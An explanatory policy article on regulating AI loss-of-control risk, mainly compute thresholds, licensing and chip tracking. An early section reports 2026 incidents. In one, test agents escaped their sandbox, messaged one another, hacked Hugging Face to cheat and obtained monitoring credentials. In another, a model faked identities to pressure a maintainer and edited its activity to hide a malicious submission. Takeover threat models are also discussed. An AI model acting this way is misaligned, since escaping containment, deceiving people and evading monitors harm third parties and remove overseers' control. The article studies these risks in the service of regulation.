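# Regulating the risk of losing control of AI: compute rules, licensing, insurance and international agreements

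## What these rules are meant to prevent

In the debate over AI regulation, loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many legal tools to prevent it, including limits on the computing power used to build AI, licences, compulsory insurance and an international treaty. Most of these tools aim at frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A handful of companies make them; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known.

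A company can lose control of such a model because engineers train it instead of writing its behaviour down as a list of instructions. They give it an enormous number of examples and exercises, and a program adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) until its output scores well. In November 2026 the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that this teaches a model to get high scores, which is different from teaching it to help anyone. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported Hinton as saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things. Such a mismatch usually does little damage in a chatbot. It matters more in an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps and can run programs, browse the internet and send messages.

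Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It is often discussed together with loss of control, but either could occur without the other. A large group of AI agents well short of superintelligence might spread across so many computers that nobody could shut it down, and a superintelligence might in principle go on doing what people ask. Hinton doubts that people could make sure of that, and compares the task to a five-year-old supervising an adult. Many people expect superintelligence to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build more capable AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this had started across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer.

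Amodei lists loss of control beside two other dangers, misuse and economic disruption. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal has a model write an attack program or a terrorist asks it about pathogens. Authorities can pursue the culprit, and the developer can try to filter such requests. Everyday harms, such as a wrong answer about a medicine or an unfair rejection of a job applicant, are usually small enough for courts and regulators to handle case by case while the developer fixes the product. In a loss of control, the AI system does harm that nobody asked for, and the developer may be among the victims.

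Legislators differ on whether to list loss of control as a separate risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American and international frameworks by the think tank CSIS, shows that all the US state bills it covers address cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. Most of these bills also list loss of control separately. It overlaps with the category of crimes, so the legal boundary between the two is blurry even in bills that name both.

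### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account five weeks later. The agents were taking a very hard test of hacking skill, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. The model that did most of the damage was a research model for internal use only. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They then divided up the work and searched other companies' systems for answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026)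 put the number of agents involved at about 1,200.

Some of the agents recognised what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. The cheating gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's grading program lacked the check they were trying to get around.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Amodei, who runs a competitor, agreed that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage.

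Once staff understood what was happening, they could still stop the agents, so this was a failure of containment rather than a lasting loss of control. The time they took to understand it is more worrying. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp the significance of those messages, and testing resumed. Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm.

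A similar incident occurred later that month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. They had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, which was common practice, to see the most the models could do. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, about one in five, and the tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models did not do this in any of their 44 runs.

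In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It invented several people and used their identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert and has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being watchful.

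The model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a game, but simulated replays make this a much weaker excuse for its behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model's reasons for thinking its targets weren't real were frequently invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced results. AISI still could not be certain when the agent in the original test thought it was being tested.

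Anthropic found four more cases, in which its Claude models had got into outside companies' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, and Meta disclosed one of its own. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people were lumping together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents broke out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Martin thought the common problem was that nobody was monitoring the tests properly. This is a fair correction, and it suggests a fairly ordinary remedy, better monitoring. That is less reassuring in the OpenAI case, where the agents had got hold of credentials from the monitoring tool.

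Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* on a bill in Congress that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

### How large is the risk?

In November, Christiano gave one of the starkest warnings about AI takeover from anyone of comparable standing. He helped invent the standard method of training models on human ratings, formerly led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined OpenAI's board. By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.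 His figure for the next year alone was about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows development. This is a different event from a takeover, since such a system might not overthrow the government. These figures are all one expert's judgements, and there is no body of past cases from which to calculate them.

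METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed the narrower question of the risk from models that already exist. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to safeguards and training in good behaviour, and thought Anthropic's evidence was far too weak to settle the claim. About two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed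 Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

METR and Christiano can both be right. If today's models are safe because they are weak, they will stop being safe as they improve, and the disagreement is about how soon that will happen and whether methods of control will improve as quickly. Amodei makes a similar argument. He fears that agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

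The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this framing. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity or the internet and argue that it will change a great deal, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that even a very capable system can do only what its access allows, and that people can limit this access in familiar ways, such as restricted permissions, audits and monitoring. They therefore want policy to make society more resilient, and they oppose confining advanced AI to a few approved companies because they think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

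These arguments predate the incidents of 2026, which give some support to both sides. At AISI, a maintainer stopped the worst attempt by taking the ordinary precaution of reading code before accepting it. At OpenAI, the agents obtained access that no one had granted them. This happened even though the model had no customers, so slow adoption was no protection.

Some politicians dismiss the danger more bluntly. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called the industry's fears about human extinction overstated and said that companies could regulate themselves, while President Trump wrote of a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson's main argument was that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, which somebody could accept and still think the risk is large.

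### Why rules that apply after the harm fit badly

Much of the law on dangerous products responds to accidents. The victims sue, the manufacturer pays, and other manufacturers take more care. Regulators study what went wrong and improve the rules. An advantage is that officials don't have to guess in advance which products will be dangerous.

Loss of control would undermine almost every step of holding a developer liable after the harm. The harm may be permanent. A model is a set of files, and if it has copied itself to many computers, every copy has to be found before anyone can say that it has stopped. After a takeover of the kind he describes, Christiano told Patel, "it would be hard for humanity to recover". In the extreme case, there would be no court left to hear a claim and perhaps nobody left to bring one. Even far less severe damage, on the scale of the hundreds of billions of dollars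 Amodei mentions, could exceed what a developer is able to pay, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking damage it could never pay for.

There is also no record of catastrophic losses of control to learn from, whereas car insurers can price policies using data from millions of crashes. Near misses are the best substitute, but they are easy to overlook. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026 and was discovered only in August, while the company was collecting test records to share with METR. Anthropic's staff then searched about 481 million records and found no further case as serious, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have done that search. There may not be many more near misses to learn from. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*,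 one of the attack's investigators called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

The current US bills that CSIS compared define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A law that applied only after harm on that scale would not cover either of the July incidents.

### Where a rule can apply

A government that wants to act earlier has four points at which to do so, with payment after harm as the fifth.

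| Point | What a government can do there | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Control who gets the specialised processors and know where they are | Export controls, chip tracking, checks on what the chips run |
| Training run | Require notice or permission before training, or limit its size | Compute thresholds, training licences, limits on pace, a treaty cap |
| Use inside the company | Learn what a model does before the public has it, and restrict its work | Disclosure duties, outside evaluators inside the company, waiting periods |
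| Release | Hold a model back until someone has tested it | Tests and audits, release licences |
| After harm | Make the developer pay | Liability, compulsory insurance |

A licence here means official permission that a developer must obtain before it trains, uses or releases a model. Some tools fit more than one row. For example, developers can test a model during training as well as before release, and an insurer can demand precautions before anything goes wrong. International bodies and treaties are a way to get several countries to follow the same rule, at whatever stage it applies, and to check that they do. Negotiators call this checking verification.

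Regulating an AI model early in its development and regulating it late have opposite weaknesses. A government can hope to track chips, because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones, but it can't tell from a chip whether the owner is building something dangerous. Testers can know much more about a model by the time it is released, but it may then be too late to undo a mistake. This is especially true of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained weights so that anyone can run or alter it, because no regulator can recall the copies.

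The incidents of July 2026 are a strong argument for the middle row. OpenAI's research model was never going to be released, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. AISI similarly concluded from its own test that harm can now come from capable agents working in research settings, as well as from people who misuse public products. Christiano goes further and argues that people might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. But a law about internal use has to identify the models it covers before any outsider has examined them. Lawmakers have mostly done this using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which the developer can estimate in advance.

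## Training compute as a trigger for regulation

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a frontier model takes so many of these that laws write the amount as a power of ten, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip's speed is measured in a confusingly similar unit, FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, compares the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed.

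Regulators count the computation used to train a model only as a stand-in for what the model can do. The main advantage of this measure is that developers know it early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimated that one to three weeks before its main training run begins, a company would typically be sure of passing a threshold, because companies don't commit that many chips without a plan. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies without a special exemption, since a frontier run needs specialised chips and many millions of dollars.

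For most of the past decade, training compute has predicted the ability of AI models fairly well. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls quite smoothly as compute rises. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which the larger training runs clearly do better. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until the skill appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly right answers. Either way, compute is a poor predictor of any single skill, which is a problem for regulators concerned about particular skills, such as hacking.

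### Two ways to estimate it

The first method uses the design of the model. Training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from the work that each parameter does for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

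Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second method uses the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. If the developer has 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and achieves 40% utilisation, the chips together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days.

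These figures are close to those of a real model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the length of the run has to guess the utilisation, which is usually between 20% and 60%. For the 65-day run, that range gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate also depends on the number format, because the same chip works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. In the design method, N should include only the parameters used for each token, which in many models are only some of the total. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both estimates and use the geometric mean (the square root of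 their product). Errors of this size are tolerable when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

### The thresholds in law

The example model passes the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on about day 18 of training. It finishes well below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's law, which the same chips would take about 181 days to reach.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
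| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption that the model poses "systemic risk", with duties to notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents and keep the model secure | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Safety plans and a duty of reasonable care | Vetoed in September 2024 |
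| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Public safety information and incident reports, with more duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |

The European threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials with limited staff need some cutoff to decide which models to examine.

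The American executive order also covered data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips. Elon Musk's company xAI reached that number at its Memphis site in July 2024.

Neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ FLOP is a known danger point. The European figure, 10²⁵, was probably meant to include the most advanced models at the time of drafting; Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 1047 used 10²⁶, but the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that no research has identified models of that size as likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters mostly agreed, and defended the number as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4.

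By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It had compute figures for 25 of the 33, and only two of those exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a much more speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Companies publish so little that Epoch inferred many of the figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some models near the threshold could therefore be misclassified.

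The number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the middle projection is right, California's threshold now covers about as many models as Europe's did in mid-2025, so setting it ten times higher delayed that level of coverage by roughly a year and a half. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years.

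### How a fixed threshold decays

Developers are learning to get the same ability from less compute. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by g each year, it falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years, or about 2.1 years when g is 3. After that time, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 10²⁵, which is well below California's threshold.

Until recently, most estimates of g were close to three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, compares three of them, including Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. One estimate, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the price of running models. The paper found that the price of reaching a given test score had been falling five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it estimated that better methods gave about a threefold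 gain a year. This is only indirect evidence about training, since a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

A newer estimate is far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate that the minimum training compute needed to reach a given test score fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages across levels of ability. It forecast a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance of a fall between twofold and 200-fold.

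| Yearly gain | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | *The Price of Progress* |
| 4× | 1.7 years | Amodei's guess in 2025 |
| 16× | 10 months | MIRI, median |
| 20× | 9 months | MIRI, forecast |
| 60× | 7 months | MIRI, weighted average |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks the more useful question for a regulator, who wants to know when the next company can match a dangerous model and how many chips it will need. The older estimate that MIRI challenges covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later improvements. But MIRI's answer depends on uncertain compute figures and on test scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests. MIRI also favours an international halt to frontier development, and proposals for a halt often use much lower thresholds,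 partly for this reason. MIRI's forecast range is wide, which is reasonable given how little is known.

Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an earlier finding that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. At small scale, all the improvements they could identify together gave a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The transformer's advantage over the design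 it replaced was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one.

If this pattern holds, a developer with few chips gains much less from published improvements than a large company does, and compute remains a barrier for longer than the 22,000-fold figure implies. But the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so applying the results to the frontier is a long extrapolation. The market evidence is less reassuring, since Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that abilities which appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available within a year in models that run on a personal computer.

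A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. As the largest training runs grow, it covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, and officials have to spend time on them. It also misses small models that, because methods have improved, have abilities that once needed a run above the threshold.

### Ability that the count misses

Pretraining used to account for about 99% of a model's training compute. Developers now follow it with much more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the good attempts. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that, by mid-2025, observers estimated the later stages at 10–20% of the total. The EU's rules still count that compute, because they cover everything a developer does to improve a model before release. But it poses a difficulty because it adds far more ability per FLOP than pretraining does, at least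 in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

A regulator who used training compute to rank some recent models by capability would have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning and other late-stage training of a smaller model. Epoch expected the fall to be temporary. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had received, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

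Reasoning at run time weakens the connection further. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the leading companies have built models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and usually do better with longer to think. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 400-billion-parameter example uses 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Processing 45 trillion tokens for its users takes as much compute as its entire training. This compute doesn't count towards any threshold, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the European, American and British rules and found that none of them attaches any duty to compute at run time. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that can think at length or try many times.

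The philosopher Toby Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that giving models more compute to think with could break regulation based on training compute, but he also gave a reason why this had not yet happened. Many techniques for using extra thinking time stop helping at some point. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its normal compute might be unable to use most of it. Raising that limit takes a lot of work by skilled researchers, so an ordinary user can't turn an old model into a frontier one just by renting more chips.

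Developers can also use run-time compute to run more copies of a model instead of having one copy think for longer. A training-compute threshold applies to one model at a time, however many agents the developer runs from it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than a single large one. The question is a practical one because agents have already worked together to attack Hugging Face.

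Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's output. The small model keeps much of the large one's ability but may take little compute to train. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the small model's ability therefore no longer reflects the original training run. OpenAI's small reasoning models, whether or not they were distilled, show what a model trained with relatively little compute can do. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and programming within a few months. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models were probably below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

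### What to count

A law could try to close some of these gaps by counting more of the compute used to develop a model. For a distilled model, it might include the compute used to train the larger teacher model. But then someone has to decide how much of that compute should count toward the student's total, and similar questions arise throughout training.

Erben and colleagues propose counting computation that directly updates the finished model's parameters or produces training material tied to that particular model. They test this rule on AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. Searching ahead to choose each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from the move took about 10¹¹. Counting the search therefore raises the total by a factor of more than 500. Their rule counts it because the search produced games that were suited to the program's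 level at that moment and would have been much less useful to another program. Modern reinforcement learning similarly has a model generate many attempts and learn from them.

The rule is less convincing in other cases. It leaves out most synthetic data (training text written by another AI model) because a developer can reuse it, yet the preamble to the EU Act names synthetic data generation as something that improves a model. It also excludes failed experiments. That seems reasonable for a single model, but Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the rule ignores much of what makes the final run efficient. If a developer combines ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into one, the study would by default count only the largest, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. The study acknowledges that a company could hide compute this way but reports no sign of it.

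Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a harder case, in which a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Should the law cover the successor? What if human researchers made half of the discovery? When they wrote this in July 2025, companies were still trying to automate such research, but if Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry, the case is no longer hypothetical.

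These questions can be answered, but state legislatures may answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies will look for whichever reading keeps them under the threshold.

### Repairing the threshold, or replacing it

The simplest fix is to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its own, and in California a state department is to recommend changes every year from 2027, though the legislature has to enact them. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ and review it twice a year. They think a threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10²⁵ already included too many older ones.

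They also suggest a threshold that moves automatically, such as one that stays at a tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch AI lists that run as Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵ and exempt the example model. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it gives up any fixed standard of danger. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, then after one year an exempt model could be equivalent to one trained today with 15 times the compute the threshold now allows. A model that could escape its developer's control does not become safer because a competitor has trained a larger one. For loss of control, there is a good case for lowering the threshold as methods improve, even though this covers more models than officials can examine closely.

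Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. Such a law might cover ordinary models from 10²⁶ FLOP and reasoning models from 10²⁴. Because the leading developers all now build reasoning models, the lower threshold would in practice apply to most frontier models.

Alternatively, a law could apply to any model with a dangerous ability, however the developer produced it. Dangerous abilities are what legislators care about, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think they make a bad trigger. Experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. These abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. Worst of all, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would make them subject to the law.

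The law review article avoids much of this problem by using compute only as a filter. A model above the threshold has to undergo tests, and the results decide whether stricter duties follow. Developers therefore can't avoid the tests by staying ignorant of what their models can do. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't cover capable models that stay below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer the law to single out companies rather than models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law already treats banks and insurers in a similar way. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a manufacturer's actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a bank's failures can make a safe product risky overnight. They think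 an AI developer is more like the bank, because it can create risks that aren't properties of a model, for example by letting a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, hiring a saboteur or quietly abolishing an internal safety check.

A rule of this kind would have covered OpenAI's research model in July 2026 without anyone calculating its training compute. It would also cover small models, experiments and large groups of agents, as long as they belong to a big developer. Spending is easier for legislators to understand than FLOP.

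Today's leading companies are far above the $1 billion trigger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Some of that paid for serving customers, but if a tenth went to research, the company would roughly reach the trigger in one quarter. In 2023 it spent $433 million, so the rule might have missed Anthropic in the year before it released Claude 3 Opus, a model that Epoch AI places above the EU's threshold.

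The main weakness of this proposal is that a newcomer could build a capable model cheaply. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips. At the speed and utilisation in the example, that many chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 141 days, and at tens of thousands of dollars each they cost far less than $1 billion. The EU's threshold would cover the resulting model, but a spending trigger could miss its developer. Companies could also argue about which expenses count as research, much as they can argue about which FLOP count as training.

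It seems better to use both triggers, so that the law covers any company that either spends heavily or trains a model above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a similar law, in which one large model brings all of its developer's risky activities under regulation. SB 53 combines the two triggers more narrowly, because its revenue test applies only to companies that have already trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. In either design, the regulator starts with a number that the company supplies and has to find a way to check it.

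## Tracking chips and checking what they run

A regulator can begin by comparing the company's figure with other evidence about the same run. Erben and colleagues suggest using the electricity the training consumed. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a 65-day run on 16,000 of them uses up to 17 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. If two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, the regulator has reason to suspect the company is breaking the rules. But a company can supply false figures that agree with one another, or leave a run out of its reports entirely. The regulator therefore needs evidence that the company doesn't control, and most proposals would get it from the chips.

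Chips are easier to police than algorithms and training data, which people can copy easily. Nvidia sells more advanced AI chips than anyone else, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the best ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. If these companies cooperate, a government can learn where nearly every new AI chip is first shipped.

Large clusters are also hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws up to 70 megawatts, about as much as 50,000 American homes, and needs large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Erben and colleagues suggest that governments keep a map of known clusters and look for undeclared ones with satellite images and energy records. They think this is feasible because few organisations own clusters big enough for frontier training. A smaller site that looks like an ordinary warehouse or data centre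 would be much harder to find.

### From the factory to the data centre

A government could keep a registry of AI chips and their owners from the first sale, much as it does for cars. The unique cryptographic key in each modern AI chip makes this possible, because the chip can use it to prove its identity. Sellers would report large sales, and owners would report resales. Such registries are still at the stage of feasibility studies.

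In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips need an export licence. It can add a foreign company to its entity list, and exports to that company then need a licence. It can also send a seller an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that shipments to a particular customer need a licence. The bureau takes these steps before a chip leaves the country. Once the chip has arrived, the buyer can resell it or move it to another country, and the seller may never find out.

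Location checks are meant to close this gap. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the time this takes sets a limit on the chip's distance:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how using several servers narrows down the location. Each response time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

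A chip's owner can delay its answers, so a slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) concludes that the checks need honest servers near the approved site. So in practice the owner has to show that the chip is where it should be, and inspectors have a reason to visit if the owner can't. The owner might also have a nearby computer answer for a distant chip. To counter this, the paper ties the answer to tiny timing differences unique to each chip. In its tests, 167 servers placed one Nvidia chip within 270 kilometres of its declared site and rejected all 11 false locations. The tests placed a newer chip to within 44 kilometres. This is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from mainland China, but not always from Malaysia.

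It is uncertain how soon location tracking could be in general use. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a rudimentary version has worked on H100s, Nvidia is developing its own, and chipmakers could add the feature to existing chips with a firmware update (a change to the chip's built-in software). But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, estimated that location tracking would take two to four years and expressed doubt that the H100 could securely prevent its owner from reinstalling older firmware. If the H100 can't, location tracking would require new chips.

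Inspectors can answer some of the questions the signals leave unresolved by visiting the site and counting the chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside a data centre's staff, question them and examine the equipment. This would make it very hard to carry out an unapproved run at a site the inspectors know about, but it wouldn't prevent runs at sites they haven't found.

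A developer can also train a model without owning any chips, by renting them from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring these companies to identify any customer with access to more than a certain amount of compute, and to find out who ultimately owns the customer and what it wants the compute for. Banks already make similar checks to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110, while it was in force, required a basic version of such checks for foreign customers who used American cloud services to train very capable models.

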